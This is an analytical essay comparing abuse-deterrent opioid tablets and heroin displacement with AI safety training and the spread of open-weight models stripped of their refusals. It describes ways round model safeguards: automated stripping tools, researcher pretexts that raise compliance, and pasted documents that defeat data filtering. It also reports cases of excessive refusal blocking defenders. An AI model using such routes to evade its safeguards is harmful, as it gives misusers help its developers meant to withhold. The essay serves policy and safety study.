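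Friction can also make people misuse a drug less often without making them stop. Among people in rural Appalachia who had abused OxyContin, the share who had done so in the past month fell from 74% with the old tablet to 33% with the new one. The average number of days of use fell proportionally more, from 13.4 a month to 1.9. A person who has to defeat the safeguard on every tablet must decide each time whether to do it, and may often decide not to.

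The threshold model predicts that casual users are the easiest to deter, but one result seems to contradict it. Non-medical use of OxyContin fell by only 28% in a national household survey, from 0.7% to 0.5% of people, while it fell by 54% and 83% in two surveys of people entering treatment. The surveys differ too much for a strict comparison, but the routes of misuse likely explain the gap. Dart and colleagues note that opioid abuse often begins with swallowing too many intact tablets, and that chewing or crushing comes later. The new design therefore hindered experienced users but left many beginners unaffected.

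With AI models the order is reversed. A beginner usually starts by asking the model for what they want, which is what safety training obstructs. It least hinders people who already know where to find a copy with the safeguards removed. Supporters of abuse-deterrent opioids compare them to seat belts, which reduce harm without preventing every injury. The comparison is fair as a defence of partial protection, but a seat belt protects determined and careless drivers alike, whereas a small obstacle deters only people who are close to giving up.

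### How many stripped models there are

Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, searched Hugging Face for models whose names or descriptions suggested that someone had weakened their safeguards. By September 2025 there were 8,608 such repositories (pages for downloading a model), belonging to 1,303 accounts. To check whether the changes worked, he gave 50 unsafe requests to 20 of the modified models and to five unmodified ones. On average, the unmodified models complied with 19.2% of the requests and the modified models with 80.0%.

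Those averages come from 25 models, not 8,608. Sokhansanj chose the 20 modified models to cover the main model families, favouring large and recent models, so they are not a random sample. The search terms also included "roleplay", which would pick up some models built for fiction. But other studies show a similar gap. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) tested different models with different requests and found that uncensored models complied 69% of the time and ordinary ones 23%. In a pilot counter-terrorism benchmark described by the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, stripped models had almost no guardrails.

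Hugging Face listed about 600 models stripped by one popular method in 2024 and more than 6,000 in 2026, according to Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*. Sokhansanj's figure for 2025, 8,608 repositories, is higher than both because it covers every method and includes repackaged copies. Many of the listings are copies. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) identified 3,471 original stripped models published between January 2024 and March 2026, and 8,164 compressed versions that run on ordinary computers. A tenfold rise in listings therefore doesn't mean ten times as many different models, let alone ten times as many users.

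### How many people use them

No one appears to have published an estimate of how many people use stripped models, so the nearest substitute is downloads. Sokhansanj's repositories had 43.1 million downloads in total, though figures were missing for about a tenth of the repositories. A single ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million. Figures reported by The Decoder imply about 6.1 billion downloads of open models in 2025, and 43.1 million is about 0.7% of that. The two totals cover different periods and kinds of model, so the true share could easily be several times higher or lower.

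Growth since then has probably been fast. The law firm Akerman, summarising a *Financial Times* investigation of May 2026, cites 13 million downloads of more than 3,500 models stripped of their safeguards with one free program. That count comes from the program's creator.

Download counts are also a poor measure of how many people use a model. Someone who rents a new cloud computer may download the same model again each time, which inflates the count. The count can also be too low, because one download can supply an online service with thousands of customers. Lin and colleagues found 52 web services running on uncensored models, one of which reportedly had more than 14,000 active users, many of them paying $19.99 a month. Those customers never download a model or remove a safeguard, so the only obstacle they face is the subscription price.

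Researchers couldn't measure deterrence even if they knew exactly what share of users ran stripped models. If these models account for less than 1% of downloads, the extra effort may be deterring most would-be misusers, or very few people may want anything that ordinary models refuse. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would need to know how many people had met a refusal they wanted to get around, and what they did next. The drug researchers could at least question people who had abused the old tablet.

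### What happened when stripping and installing became easier

The growth of stripped models gives some evidence of how friction affects the people who make and install them. Removing a model's safeguards took some knowledge of its inner workings until late 2025, when a free program automated the job. 10a Labs counted about 89 new original stripped models a month in the 22 months before the program's release, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. The number of accounts that had produced at least one grew from roughly 640 to more than 1,055.

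This is only a before-and-after comparison, and developers were also releasing more capable open models to strip. The size and timing of the jump still suggest that the work involved had been holding many people back, though by that point there was little of it. Michigan Public reports that the program can finish in a few minutes on a cheap laptop, so even without a ready-stripped copy, people now need about as long as the ten minutes in the invented example.

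People published about 30 applications built on stripped models each month on the code-sharing site GitHub in mid-2024, and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The rise began in mid-2025, months before anyone could strip a model automatically. 10a Labs links it instead to the growth of a registry that lets users install a model with a single command. The instructions for 43% of the applications mention that registry, while 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. One family of stripped models powers 30% of the applications, mainly because the registry offers it by default.

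If this reading is right, the difficulty of removing safeguards mattered to the few people who produce stripped models, while the many who use them were affected by how hard it was to find and install one. Safety training affects only the difficulty of removal. The difficulty of finding and installing a stripped model depends on websites, file formats and default settings, which the model's developer doesn't control.

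### Impulsive, casual, skilled and organised misusers

An impulsive misuser acts in anger, craving or despair that may pass within hours. A delay could be enough to stop them, however much effort they would have been willing to make. Safety training might do the most good for the least effort with these people, but there is little evidence about them. Developers can't see what people ask a downloaded model, and someone in a passing crisis is more likely to open a ready-made chatbot than to install a model. For pills, the best source is probably the poison-centre data, which cover people from first-time users to those with a long dependence.

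Stripping a model of its safeguards can change its tone as well as the information it gives an impulsive person. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at a counter-terrorism research centre supported by the US Department of Homeland Security, told NPR that some stripped models respond to a violent plan with cheerful encouragement. An isolated user might find such encouragement harder to resist than a list of facts.

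Casual misusers want something the model refuses but won't work hard for it. Their best-documented interest is sex. Lin and colleagues sorted 11,598 uncensored models by the purposes their makers described, and about 30% were for explicit role-play, compared with less than 4% for offensive computer security. Of the 52 web services, 37 offered explicit role-play and 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code. Much of this material harms nobody, and some of it is criminal. (The 11,598 also include models that never had safeguards to remove, so their download totals can't show how popular stripping is.)

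Requests to image tools suggest what casual users do when almost nothing stands in their way. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) monitored requests to AI tools that run directly on Hugging Face's website. It classed 73% of the requests as sexual, and 83% of those as attempts to undress or otherwise sexualise a person. Requests for text may follow a different pattern, and these tools may attract people looking for such images. But the result makes it hard to assume that casual misuse is rare or harmless when it is easy.

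Skilled misusers can remove a safeguard themselves, so safety training delays them by only minutes. Most people who publish stripped models seem to be hobbyists, and 61% of the accounts that 10a Labs identified had published only one. They affect everyone else more than one would expect from their numbers. On underground forums, Lin and colleagues found experienced users giving newcomers detailed instructions and sharing software. Each person who does this lowers *c* for people who would otherwise have been deterred.

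Organised misusers, such as criminal businesses, can spread the cost of removing safeguards over many customers or victims, so almost none of the removal costs that researchers have measured would matter to them. 10a Labs classed 411 of 1,643 applications (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning they were designed for hacking, fraud, malware or similar ends. An AI system did the sorting, and nobody checked its accuracy. The applications were also all published, so those of a gang or government working in private would not be among them.

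Evidence about terrorists is even thinner. In *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of 'Jailbroken' AI* (2026), the US House Committee on Homeland Security said that extremists are increasingly turning to models without safeguards, but gave no figures. Michigan Public describes one member of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have researched explosives with an uncensored model. Such cases show that some extremists know about models without safeguards, but not how many others were stopped by a refusal, since people who give up are not recorded.

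### Legitimate reasons to remove a safeguard

Many people who remove safeguards have no harmful purpose. In Michigan Public's account of legitimate uses, Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, says security researchers need to understand attacks, and Hunter says police may want to simulate a terrorist plot. Lin and colleagues counted 1,390 models for professional tasks that ordinary models tend to refuse, including medical and anatomical questions, coding, and security work. 10a Labs found that 75% of the applications it examined could serve either legitimate or harmful ends, and that one in six of all those examined simply processed documents.

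Refusals can obstruct defenders at a bad moment. According to a summary on news.baeke.info (2026), Hugging Face staff tried to use leading closed models to analyse code from an attack on the company's systems, but the models refused. The staff finished the analysis with an open model on their own machines. The summary doesn't describe that model as having had its safeguards removed, so the case shows that excessive refusals can hinder defenders and that having an alternative helps, but not that defenders need to remove safeguards.

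What counts as unsafe also depends on who decides. Some of Sokhansanj's 50 test requests conflict with Chinese rules but would be lawful in many other countries, such as requests for a poem praising Tibetan independence or for help organising an unauthorised strike in Shenzhen. Complying with these raises a modified model's score for unsafe behaviour, just as writing a phishing message does. A Chinese labour organiser might remove a model's refusals solely to get this kind of help.

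The threshold model also applies to legitimate users. The invented example can be extended to include 4,000 legitimate users who meet an unwanted refusal for every 1,000 would-be misusers. If both groups are equally patient, a safeguard that takes a day to remove turns away 3,800 legitimate users along with 950 misusers. Whether that is justified depends on how valuable the lost work was and how much harm the misusers would have done. Almost any number of disappointed users might be acceptable to prevent help with a biological weapon, but far fewer would be acceptable to prevent explicit fiction.

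Some people object to safeguards in principle. The developer of a program for removing them told NPR that AI models, like search engines, are tools for retrieving and processing information, and that criminals use them as they use other tools. He also objected that a few large companies decide what is acceptable, and argued that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, their power will become permanent. The comparison with search engines works when a model repeats what anyone can look up. It is weaker when the model plans, writes code or corrects a user's mistakes, since a search engine leaves that work to the user. The argument about power is harder to answer, because it would still apply even if every refusal prevented some harm.

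A related defence concerns privacy. In *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (2026), published by the *Journal of Democracy*, Alex Gladstein argues that dissidents need models they can run themselves, because governments can obtain their conversations from companies that run closed models. This supports publishing weights, but a dissident could have that privacy with every safeguard in place. Removing safeguards would help only when the model refuses something the dissident needs.

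Sokhansanj suggests that developers could reduce demand for stripped models by letting communities or individuals adjust a model's values within limits. In the threshold model, this would lower the value of removal to legitimate users but not to people who want help with a crime. It might also reduce the supply of stripped models, if some of the hobbyists who publish them no longer had a reason to make them. The developer who spoke to NPR would probably continue, since he is already working to keep his program available in case sites like Hugging Face take stripped models down.

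## Which kinds of misuse the protection covers

People misuse a product in several ways, and a safeguard usually obstructs only some of them. The threshold model simplifies this by treating a safeguard as one obstacle to one kind of misuse. A crush-resistant tablet is harder to snort but no harder to swallow. A language model may refuse to answer a question about explosives and then help someone hide a plot from the police. The value of a safeguard therefore depends on how much harm comes from the kinds of misuse it obstructs.

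Suppose that a share *s* of the harm from a product comes by one route, and that the safeguard stops a share *d* of that harm. Adding up the routes gives

*share of harm prevented = s₁d₁ + s₂d₂ + … − a*

where *a* is any harm the safeguard adds, mainly by sending people from one route to a worse one. If snorting causes 20% of the harm from a drug, a tablet that nobody can snort prevents at most 20% of it. It prevents less if some of the people who used to snort the drug begin to inject it, and if *a* is large enough, the safeguard does more harm than good.

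### Swallowing intact pills

Crush resistance does not stop someone from swallowing several intact tablets at once. In its 2015 guidance, the FDA called this the most common form of abuse and noted that deterrent technologies had not yet proved successful against it. An aversive ingredient could help in principle, since the guidance allows for ones that act when someone takes more than the directed dose. But it would also cause unpleasant effects in a patient who took an extra tablet by mistake.

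How much the gap matters depends on the drug. People who abuse the common immediate-release pills that combine an opioid with acetaminophen (paracetamol) mostly swallow them, so the FDA warned that deterring snorting might not meaningfully reduce overall abuse of those pills. *Can abuse deterrent formulations make a difference?* describes research that identified ten factors that affect how much an opioid product appeals to people with a history of abusing such drugs. The factors accounted well for the preferences of people who snorted, smoked or injected the drugs, but not for those of people who swallowed them. Designs that make the drug hard to extract probably matter most to the first group.

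Some routes of misuse are more dangerous than others, though. According to *Intranasal Pharmacokinetics of Morphine ARER, a Novel Abuse-Deterrent Formulation*, injecting or snorting morphine carries a greater risk of death or other major harm than swallowing it. A tablet that deters only the minority of users who inject or snort could therefore prevent a disproportionately large share of the harm.

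The same study shows how narrow the evidence for a deterrent can be. Experienced opioid users snorted two kinds of crushed extended-release morphine, and their peak blood level of morphine was 49% lower with the deterrent version. That is good evidence about snorting, but the study did not test injection.

To estimate what a new design could achieve, researchers also need to know which routes people used before it was introduced. Butler, Black and colleagues (2011), in *Abuse risks and routes of administration of different prescription opioid compounds*, set out to provide that baseline from 2009 assessments of 59,792 people entering treatment at 464 facilities. Nobody appears to have compiled a similar baseline for open-weight models.

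### Opana ER: from snorting to injection

Opana ER was an extended-release form of the opioid oxymorphone, which the FDA approved in 2006 for patients who needed pain relief around the clock. In 2012 its maker, Endo Pharmaceuticals, replaced the tablet with one intended to be harder to snort or inject. The new tablet met the standards for approval, but the FDA refused to let Endo label it abuse-deterrent because the data did not show that it could be expected to meaningfully reduce abuse (FDA, 2017).

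Abuse of Opana ER shifted from snorting to injection after Endo redesigned the drug. Endo had meant the new design to hinder both, but it evidently hindered snorting more.

The first sign of trouble came within months, in August 2012, when Tennessee's health department sent out an alert about a rare and dangerous blood disorder among people who injected drugs. The disorder causes clots in small vessels. *Thrombotic Thrombocytopenic Purpura (TTP)–Like Illness Associated with Intravenous Opana ER Abuse* reports that the odds of having injected the new tablet were 35 times as high among the patients as in the comparison group. Because the study was small, the true figure could be anywhere from about 4 to 312, but even 4 would be a strong association.

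A much larger outbreak followed in Scott County, a poor rural area of Indiana where only five people had been diagnosed with HIV in the ten years to 2013. According to Peters (2016), health workers found 181 HIV infections linked to the outbreak between November 2014 and November 2015. Of those infected, 87.8% had injected extended-release oxymorphone in the previous year, and 92.3% also had hepatitis C. Investigators analysed the virus from 159 people, and in 157 of them it was so similar that a single strain must have spread quickly among people sharing syringes. It spread more easily because free HIV testing had ended when a clinic closed in 2013, and because state law prohibited syringe exchanges until the governor declared an emergency in March 2015.

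The outbreak is weaker evidence against the new tablet than it first appears. In *Community Outbreak of HIV Infection Linked to Injection Drug Use of Oxymorphone*, Conrad, Bradley and colleagues (2015) reported while the investigation was still under way that people were most often injecting 40-milligram tablets "not designed to resist crushing or dissolving". That description doesn't fit the reformulated Opana ER. Peters names Opana ER as a drug that people injected, and the FDA attributed the outbreak to the reformulated version, but neither gives the share of injections that involved each kind of tablet. If many involved unprotected tablets, the new design can't have caused all of the injecting. The national shift in routes and the illness in Tennessee are stronger evidence against the new design.

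The FDA took several years to act. Its *Regulatory History of Opana ER* (2017) records that officials were worried about the shift to injection and planned to consult outside advisers, but cancelled the meeting after Endo withdrew an application in August 2016. The advisers met in March 2017, and Brooks (2017), in *CDC Outbreak Investigations Involving OPANA® ER*, presented the Tennessee and Indiana investigations on behalf of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The advisers voted 18 to 8 that the drug's benefits no longer outweighed its risks. On 8 June the FDA asked Endo to take the tablet off the market, the first time it had sought to remove an opioid from sale because of the public health consequences of abuse. Endo agreed on 6 July (Brennan 2017, *Endo Pulls Opioid From US Market at FDA's Request*).

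The FDA had described the general danger in its 2015 guidance, published the month after Indiana declared the emergency. If people both snort and inject a drug, a design that deters only snorting may push them towards injection, which spreads more infectious disease. The agency wants manufacturers to anticipate such shifts when they evaluate a new product.

An invented example shows how a few people switching to injection can cancel the benefit of a new tablet. Suppose that 100 people abuse a drug: 60 swallow it, 30 snort it and 10 inject it. Each person who swallows it suffers 1 unit of harm a year, each who snorts it 2, and each who injects it 10, for a total of 220. A new tablet then makes snorting impossible. Of the 30 who snorted, 15 give up the drug, 10 start swallowing it and 5 start injecting it. Now 15% fewer people abuse the drug, but the total harm is still 220 units, 70 from swallowing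 and 150 from injection. Someone who measured only snorting would miss this and call the tablet a complete success. If just one of the 15 who gave up had started injecting instead, the total harm would have risen to 230.

### What models refuse and what they let through

Safety training also covers some routes to misuse better than others, depending on what a person asks about and how they ask. Tech Against Terrorism, an advocacy organisation that works against terrorists' use of technology, tested both in July 2026 when it ran the pilot of the Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark. It put single written questions to 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, and graded nearly 2,500 responses.

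The models refused outright 57% of the time. In another 15% of cases, they objected or warned about the danger but then supplied the material. Judging responses only by how they began could therefore have produced a refusal rate of 72%.

The testers measured uplift by searching the web for answers to the same questions, collecting what a competent person could have found in a comparable time, and grading how much the model added. By this measure, about a third of the responses gave real help. Fifteen of the 27 models gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond the public material.

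The models complied 17% of the time when a question stated a harmful aim, and 42% of the time when the same question came from someone claiming to be a researcher. Developers want some of that increase, because real researchers do ask such questions. But a model can't check the claim, so a would-be misuser can improve the chance of compliance by adding a sentence. Pill users who switched from snorting to injecting, by contrast, had to accept a more dangerous habit.

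Coverage was just as uneven by subject. The models refused roughly 80% of requests about explosives but complied with roughly two-thirds of those about operational security (keeping a plot hidden), planning by AI agents, and autonomous operations. Tech Against Terrorism concludes that developers had guarded against the questions they expected.

A model's overall refusal rate therefore depends on the mix of test questions. Suppose a model refuses 80% of requests about explosives and a third of requests about operational security. If nine in ten test questions concern explosives and the rest concern operational security, its overall refusal rate is about 75%. If only one in ten concerns explosives, the same model's rate is about 38%.

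Two of the 27 models were stripped versions of open-weight models that other people had made, and they complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. If the 57% average refusal rate includes these two and every model answered equally many questions, the ordinary models refused about 61% of the time. Two models are a small sample, but stripping can make the most difference on topics where ordinary models usually refuse. If an ordinary model already helps with two-thirds of questions about operational security, stripping can raise its compliance there by at most about 33 percentage points, compared with up to 80 points on explosives, where it refuses 80% of requests.

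The pilot covered only 26 of the 152 kinds of terrorist misuse that its designers had listed. It allowed no follow-up questions or second attempts, so a persistent user would probably get more help from the models than the testers did. Tech Against Terrorism paid for the pilot itself and decided what counted as real help. It also wants developers to adopt public tests of this kind, so it has some interest in finding gaps. Because the testers wrote the questions, the results can't show which ones terrorists actually ask. The pilot helps to estimate *d* in the formula above for some routes but leaves *s* unknown.

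### Refusing to help and being unable to help

A model may fail to provide harmful help because it refuses or because it lacks the knowledge or skill. The two can look much the same to the person asking, but they protect against different methods of misuse. A refusal depends on how the model interprets the request, so a better excuse may get past it, and stripping out the model's safeguards removes it. Neither method works if the model lacks the ability to help.

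Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, is an example of a model with weak refusals and limited ability. Days before Moonshot was due to publish the weights in July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation released a joint assessment of the model's hacking skills. They found that its safeguards did not stop it from trying to write exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) or carry out attacks (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

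Kimi K3's skill limited what it could do. One test simulated an attack on a company's network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps. The assessors also gave the models 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome, while the best American models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

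The assessors had switched off the American models' external safeguards, so the comparison mainly measures ability. It was also preliminary, and no one was defending the simulated network. Still, on these tests Kimi K3's refusals blocked almost nothing, and only its lack of skill protected against misuse.

It isn't clear why Kimi K3 fell behind. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises the possibility that it was distilled, or trained on another model's output. If so, it might have seen few examples of work that the other model refuses to do. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) places the gap more in reliability (keeping a long operation on course and recovering from setbacks) than in basic knowledge of security. Whatever the cause, nobody had designed the weakness as a safeguard, and it didn't last.

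In October 2026 Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, and this time it did try to limit the model's skill. It removed cyberattack material from the training text and from the practice tasks used in reinforcement learning, but kept general coding, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws:

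| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The filtering doubled the share of tasks that the new model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but removed only about a sixth of its improvement over Kimi K3. The model gained about 48 percentage points, compared with the roughly 57 it would have gained without the filtering.

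Moonshot said it wanted to avoid publishing weights that extend the "absolute frontier of cyber capability". The cuts kept the new model below DeepSeek's, which it would otherwise have overtaken. An attacker who could already get DeepSeek's model therefore gained little from this release, at least on this test. But anyone who had been relying on Kimi K3 could now get a model from the same company that was far better at hacking.

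Moonshot's decision to keep general coding probably explains much of the remaining ability, because a person who can read and write complicated programs already has some of the skills needed to find their flaws. Casper and colleagues conclude from earlier studies that filtering works best on whole fields of science or engineering and less well on niche topics or simple tendencies such as toxicity. They leave open whether it can limit skills, such as hacking, that are closely tied to useful ones. Judging by Kimi K3.1 Pro, filtering can lower such a skill somewhat without removing it.

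### Supplying the missing knowledge

Filtering has its own gap, which O'Brien and colleagues found when they supplied hazardous information along with their questions. Filtering keeps particular facts out of a model's weights, but the model still learns to read technical prose, combine what it reads and apply it to a problem. Because the model also draws on the text in its prompt, a user who pastes in the right documents can supply the missing facts for that conversation without altering the model.

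The user doesn't always have to find the documents, because a model connected to a search tool can look for them. The size of the model's context window is not much of a limit either. AsiaOne reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro can take in a million tokens at once, enough for several long books.

Documents can probably replace missing facts better than missing skill. Someone who wants a protocol from a scientific paper may need little beyond the paper. A manual would help a model like Kimi K3 less, if Irregular is right that its main weakness was keeping a long attack on course. Filtering may therefore protect better against misuse that requires practice than against misuse that requires a few published facts.

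Refusal training and filtering can partly make up for each other's gaps:

| What the user does | Refusal training alone | Filtering alone |
|---|---|---|
| Asks openly for harmful help | The model often refuses | The model lacks the facts |
| Gives an innocent reason | The model refuses less often | The model lacks the facts |
| Supplies documents or a search tool | The model may still refuse | The model can use what it reads |
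| Strips the model | No protection | The model lacks the facts |
| Strips the model and supplies documents | No protection | The model can use what it reads |

O'Brien and colleagues tested a combination of this kind by adding circuit breaking to their filtered models. Circuit breaking is a form of training that scrambles a model's internal processing of hazardous material, so it can interfere even when the facts come from a document the user has supplied. The two methods complemented each other, but none of the defences the researchers tested withstood an attack that combined further training with supplied documents. An attacker who had to retrain the model and find the documents alone might give up. But when someone has already published a copy of the model with its safeguards removed, the attacker needs only the documents, which a search tool may find.

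## What opioid users turned to after OxyContin was reformulated

A safeguard can stop people from misusing one product without reducing their desire for what it gave them, so they may turn to another source of the same or a similar thing. This is called displacement. When Cicero and Ellis questioned people in treatment after Purdue changed the OxyContin tablet, heroin was the substitute they named most often. The sample was far too small to show how many people switched nationwide or how many died as a result. Two teams of economists tried to estimate this from death records, and both concluded that the new tablet caused a surge in heroin deaths large enough to cancel its benefit. Researchers at the FDA and elsewhere used survey data and found no sign that the new tablet had pushed people towards heroin.

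### How displaced harm adds up

Suppose that a safeguard prevents *D* harmful uses of a product. A share *r* of those uses moves to a substitute, and each displaced use does *h* times as much harm as the original use would have done. If one original use does one unit of harm, the safeguard removes *D* units and displacement adds back *D × r × h*. The overall result is

*change in harm = −D(1 − rh)*

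For example, if a safeguard prevents 1,000 uses that would each cause one unit of harm, and 20% of them move to a substitute that is three times as harmful, total harm falls by 400 units. If the substitute is five times as harmful, *rh* equals 1 and the benefit disappears. If it is eight times as harmful, total harm rises by 600 units. Even a small amount of displacement can cancel the benefit if the substitute is dangerous enough. When *h* is 20, one displaced use in 20 is enough to cancel it.

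The same arithmetic applies when people change how they take a drug. In the earlier example of a hypothetical tablet that nobody could snort, *r* was 0.5 and *h* averaged 2, so total harm stayed the same. When there are several substitutes, *rh* is the sum of *r* times *h* for each one.

Researchers can use death records to estimate *rh* for deaths by comparing the heroin deaths that a new tablet caused with the OxyContin deaths it prevented, but this comparison doesn't show how many people switched. Surveys of drug use can help them estimate *r*, but provide little information about how deadly the substitute is.

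### Comparing states with more and less OxyContin misuse

The American heroin death rate stayed fairly steady for a decade before 2010, then rose from 1.0 per 100,000 people in 2010 to 3.4 in 2014. The timing suggests that the new tablet contributed, but authorities were also closing pill mills and monitoring prescriptions more closely. Because Purdue replaced the tablet everywhere at once, researchers had no unaffected state to use as a comparison.

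Alpert and colleagues used a method called difference-in-differences to compare states that the reformulation affected to different degrees. The new tablet should have had a larger effect in states where more people had misused OxyContin, because more people there lost their usual drug. In the method's simplest form, if heroin deaths rise by 3 per 100,000 in high-misuse states and by 1 per 100,000 in low-misuse states, researchers attribute the difference of 2 to the new tablet.

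The full version uses every state's own misuse rate instead of sorting states into two groups:

*heroin death rate = state's usual level + national effect for that year + δ × state's misuse rate before 2010*

The state's usual level accounts for lasting differences between states, and the national effect accounts for nationwide changes, such as a general fall in heroin prices. The model estimates a separate *δ* for each year. If the new tablet increased heroin deaths, *δ* should stay near zero until 2010 and then rise. The method assumes that without the new tablet, heroin deaths in high- and low-misuse states would have continued to move in parallel.

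The misuse rates came from a national household survey covering 2004 to 2009, and the death counts came from death certificates up to 2013. Before 2010, a state's rate of OxyContin misuse had almost no correlation with its heroin death rate (0.019), and heroin deaths followed similar trends in high- and low-misuse states. The trends diverged in 2011 and moved further apart over the next two years. For each additional percentage point of earlier misuse, a state's OxyContin misuse fell by about 0.8 points more, and it had about 2.5 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people in 2013. Dividing 2.5 by 0.8 gives the main estimate of 3.1 more heroin deaths per 100,000 for each percentage-point fall in misuse.

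Alpert and colleagues also tested other explanations. Leaving out Florida, Kentucky and West Virginia, the states most involved in the pill-mill trade, lowered the estimate only from 2.5 to 2.2. Misuse of prescription painkillers in general didn't predict a rise in heroin deaths, which suggests that the cause was specific to OxyContin. Heroin prices had not fallen further in high-misuse states, and cocaine deaths showed no similar pattern.

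Researchers estimated the national effect by predicting how heroin deaths would have grown in a state with no OxyContin misuse before 2010. The national heroin death rate rose by 101% between 2010 and 2013, while the predicted growth without the new tablet was 21%. The new tablet could therefore account for as much as 80% of the increase. This is an upper estimate, and it relies on extrapolation because every state had some misuse.

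Their finding on total overdose deaths is less certain than the one on heroin. They found no net effect, but the margin of error was wide: for each percentage point of earlier misuse, the result could be anything from about 4 fewer overdose deaths per 100,000 to about 7 more. They could not detect a benefit or a harm, which is weaker than showing that the two cancelled out. (The FDA's advisers were similarly unconvinced in 2020, when only one of them voted that the tablet had reduced overdoses.)

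Their figures also put *rh* at roughly 0.9, before counting any extra deaths from fentanyl, a much stronger synthetic opioid. For each point of earlier misuse, deaths in which the only opioids involved were from the group that includes oxycodone fell by about 2.7 per 100,000, while heroin deaths rose by 2.5. But the fall could have been anywhere from almost nothing to about 5.5, so the rise in heroin deaths could have cancelled half of the benefit or far exceeded it.

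### Rhode Island and Illinois

Rhode Island had the highest rate of OxyContin misuse before 2010, at 1.15%, and Illinois had the lowest, at 0.26%, a difference of 0.89 percentage points. According to the estimates above, misuse should have fallen by about 0.71 points more in Rhode Island (0.89 × 0.8), leading to about 2.2 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people in 2013 (0.71 × 3.1).

Rhode Island has about a million people, so this comes to roughly 22 deaths in a year, on top of those it would have had with Illinois's rate of misuse. The extra fall in misuse corresponds to about 7,100 people. On average, then, there was one more heroin death for every 320 or so people who stopped misusing OxyContin. (These are predictions from the pattern across all states, not counts of what happened in Rhode Island.)

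The 22 deaths don't show how many of the 7,100 people took up heroin. If 4% of those who switched died within the year, about 550 people switched, or 8% of the 7,100. If only 1% died, about 2,200 switched, or 31%. Alpert and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether a few people switched and faced a high risk of death or many switched and faced a lower one. They found that for each additional percentage point of earlier misuse in a state, heroin treatment admissions rose by about 51 per 100,000 people in 2012, while deaths rose by 1.7. This suggests that heroin use itself grew considerably.

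### The month when heroin deaths began to climb

Annual figures can't separate the effect of OxyContin's reformulation in August 2010 from that of a law that took effect later that year. Evans, Lieber and Power (2018), in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, therefore used monthly data and a structural-break method. They fitted a trend to the national heroin death rate and allowed it to change in a particular month. They repeated this for each possible month to find the one where allowing a change most improved the fit.

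That month was September 2010, just after Purdue stopped shipping the old tablet. Trends in oxycodone shipments and prescriptions, recreational use of painkillers and medical visits for heroin poisoning also changed in August 2010 or soon afterwards. The US Drug Enforcement Administration tracks seven other opioids, and none showed a similar downturn that quarter. A general crackdown on opioids would probably have affected some of them too. The legal price of oxycodone had not suddenly risen either.

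Evans and colleagues then divided the states into four groups according to whether they had been above or below the median in heroin deaths and in oxycodone use. They treated a high heroin death rate as a sign that heroin was easy to get. Heroin deaths rose faster in all four groups after August 2010, but the change was largest in states that had been above the median on both measures. This pattern would be expected if people switched from OxyContin to heroin, since they would need both a reason to switch and a supply of heroin.

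Deaths from opioids other than heroin had been rising quickly and then levelled off, but combined deaths from heroin and other opioids did not fall. Evans and colleagues concluded that one heroin death had replaced each opioid death that the new tablet prevented, so *rh* in the formula was about 1.

Their method dates the change more precisely than comparing annual figures would, but it can't rule out that another event in the same few weeks caused it. The conclusion about one-for-one replacement also depends on how many people would have died from prescription opioids if the earlier trend had continued, which nobody could observe. The two teams of economists used different methods and reached similar results, though both relied on much the same death records.

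### Heroin was already spreading before 2010

Compton, Jones and Baldwin argued in a 2016 review that neither the reformulated tablet nor other restrictions on opioids were the main cause of the heroin epidemic, because people had begun moving from prescription opioids to heroin earlier. Tetrault (2016), summarising the review in *Exploration of the Complex Interrelationship Between Nonmedical Use of Prescription Opioids*, adds that few people make this move, and that those who do are mainly people who use opioids often or are already dependent. According to MDedge's *Increased heroin use may not be linked to rise in prescription opioid*, the review cited a figure of 3.6% for the share of non-medical opioid users who start using heroin within five years.

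*Intertwined Epidemics*, a study of hospital admissions for overdose from 1993 to 2009, found that heroin admissions were already accelerating after 2006, before OxyContin was reformulated in 2010. Heroin was also becoming cheaper, purer and more plentiful as pills became harder to get, according to *The Opioid/Overdose Crisis as a Dialectics of Pain, Despair, and One-Sided Struggle*.

Alpert and colleagues accept that heroin deaths had risen slightly since 2007, but argue that this doesn't explain why the trend changed so sharply in 2010. A national fall in heroin prices also doesn't explain why deaths rose most where OxyContin misuse had been common. Still, since deaths were already rising, heroin use would probably have grown somewhat even without the new tablet.

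The low rate of switching is weaker evidence than it seems, because so many people were misusing opioids. About 10.3 million Americans used prescription opioids non-medically in 2014. If 3.6% of a group that size took up heroin over five years, that would be about 370,000 people. *Vital Signs*, a report on heroin users from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, put the number of people who abused or were dependent on heroin in 2013 at 517,000, which was nearly 150%, or roughly 310,000 people, more than in 2007. The 370,000 and 310,000 figures measure different things, but they show that even if few opioid users switch, they can add substantially to the much smaller population of heroin users.

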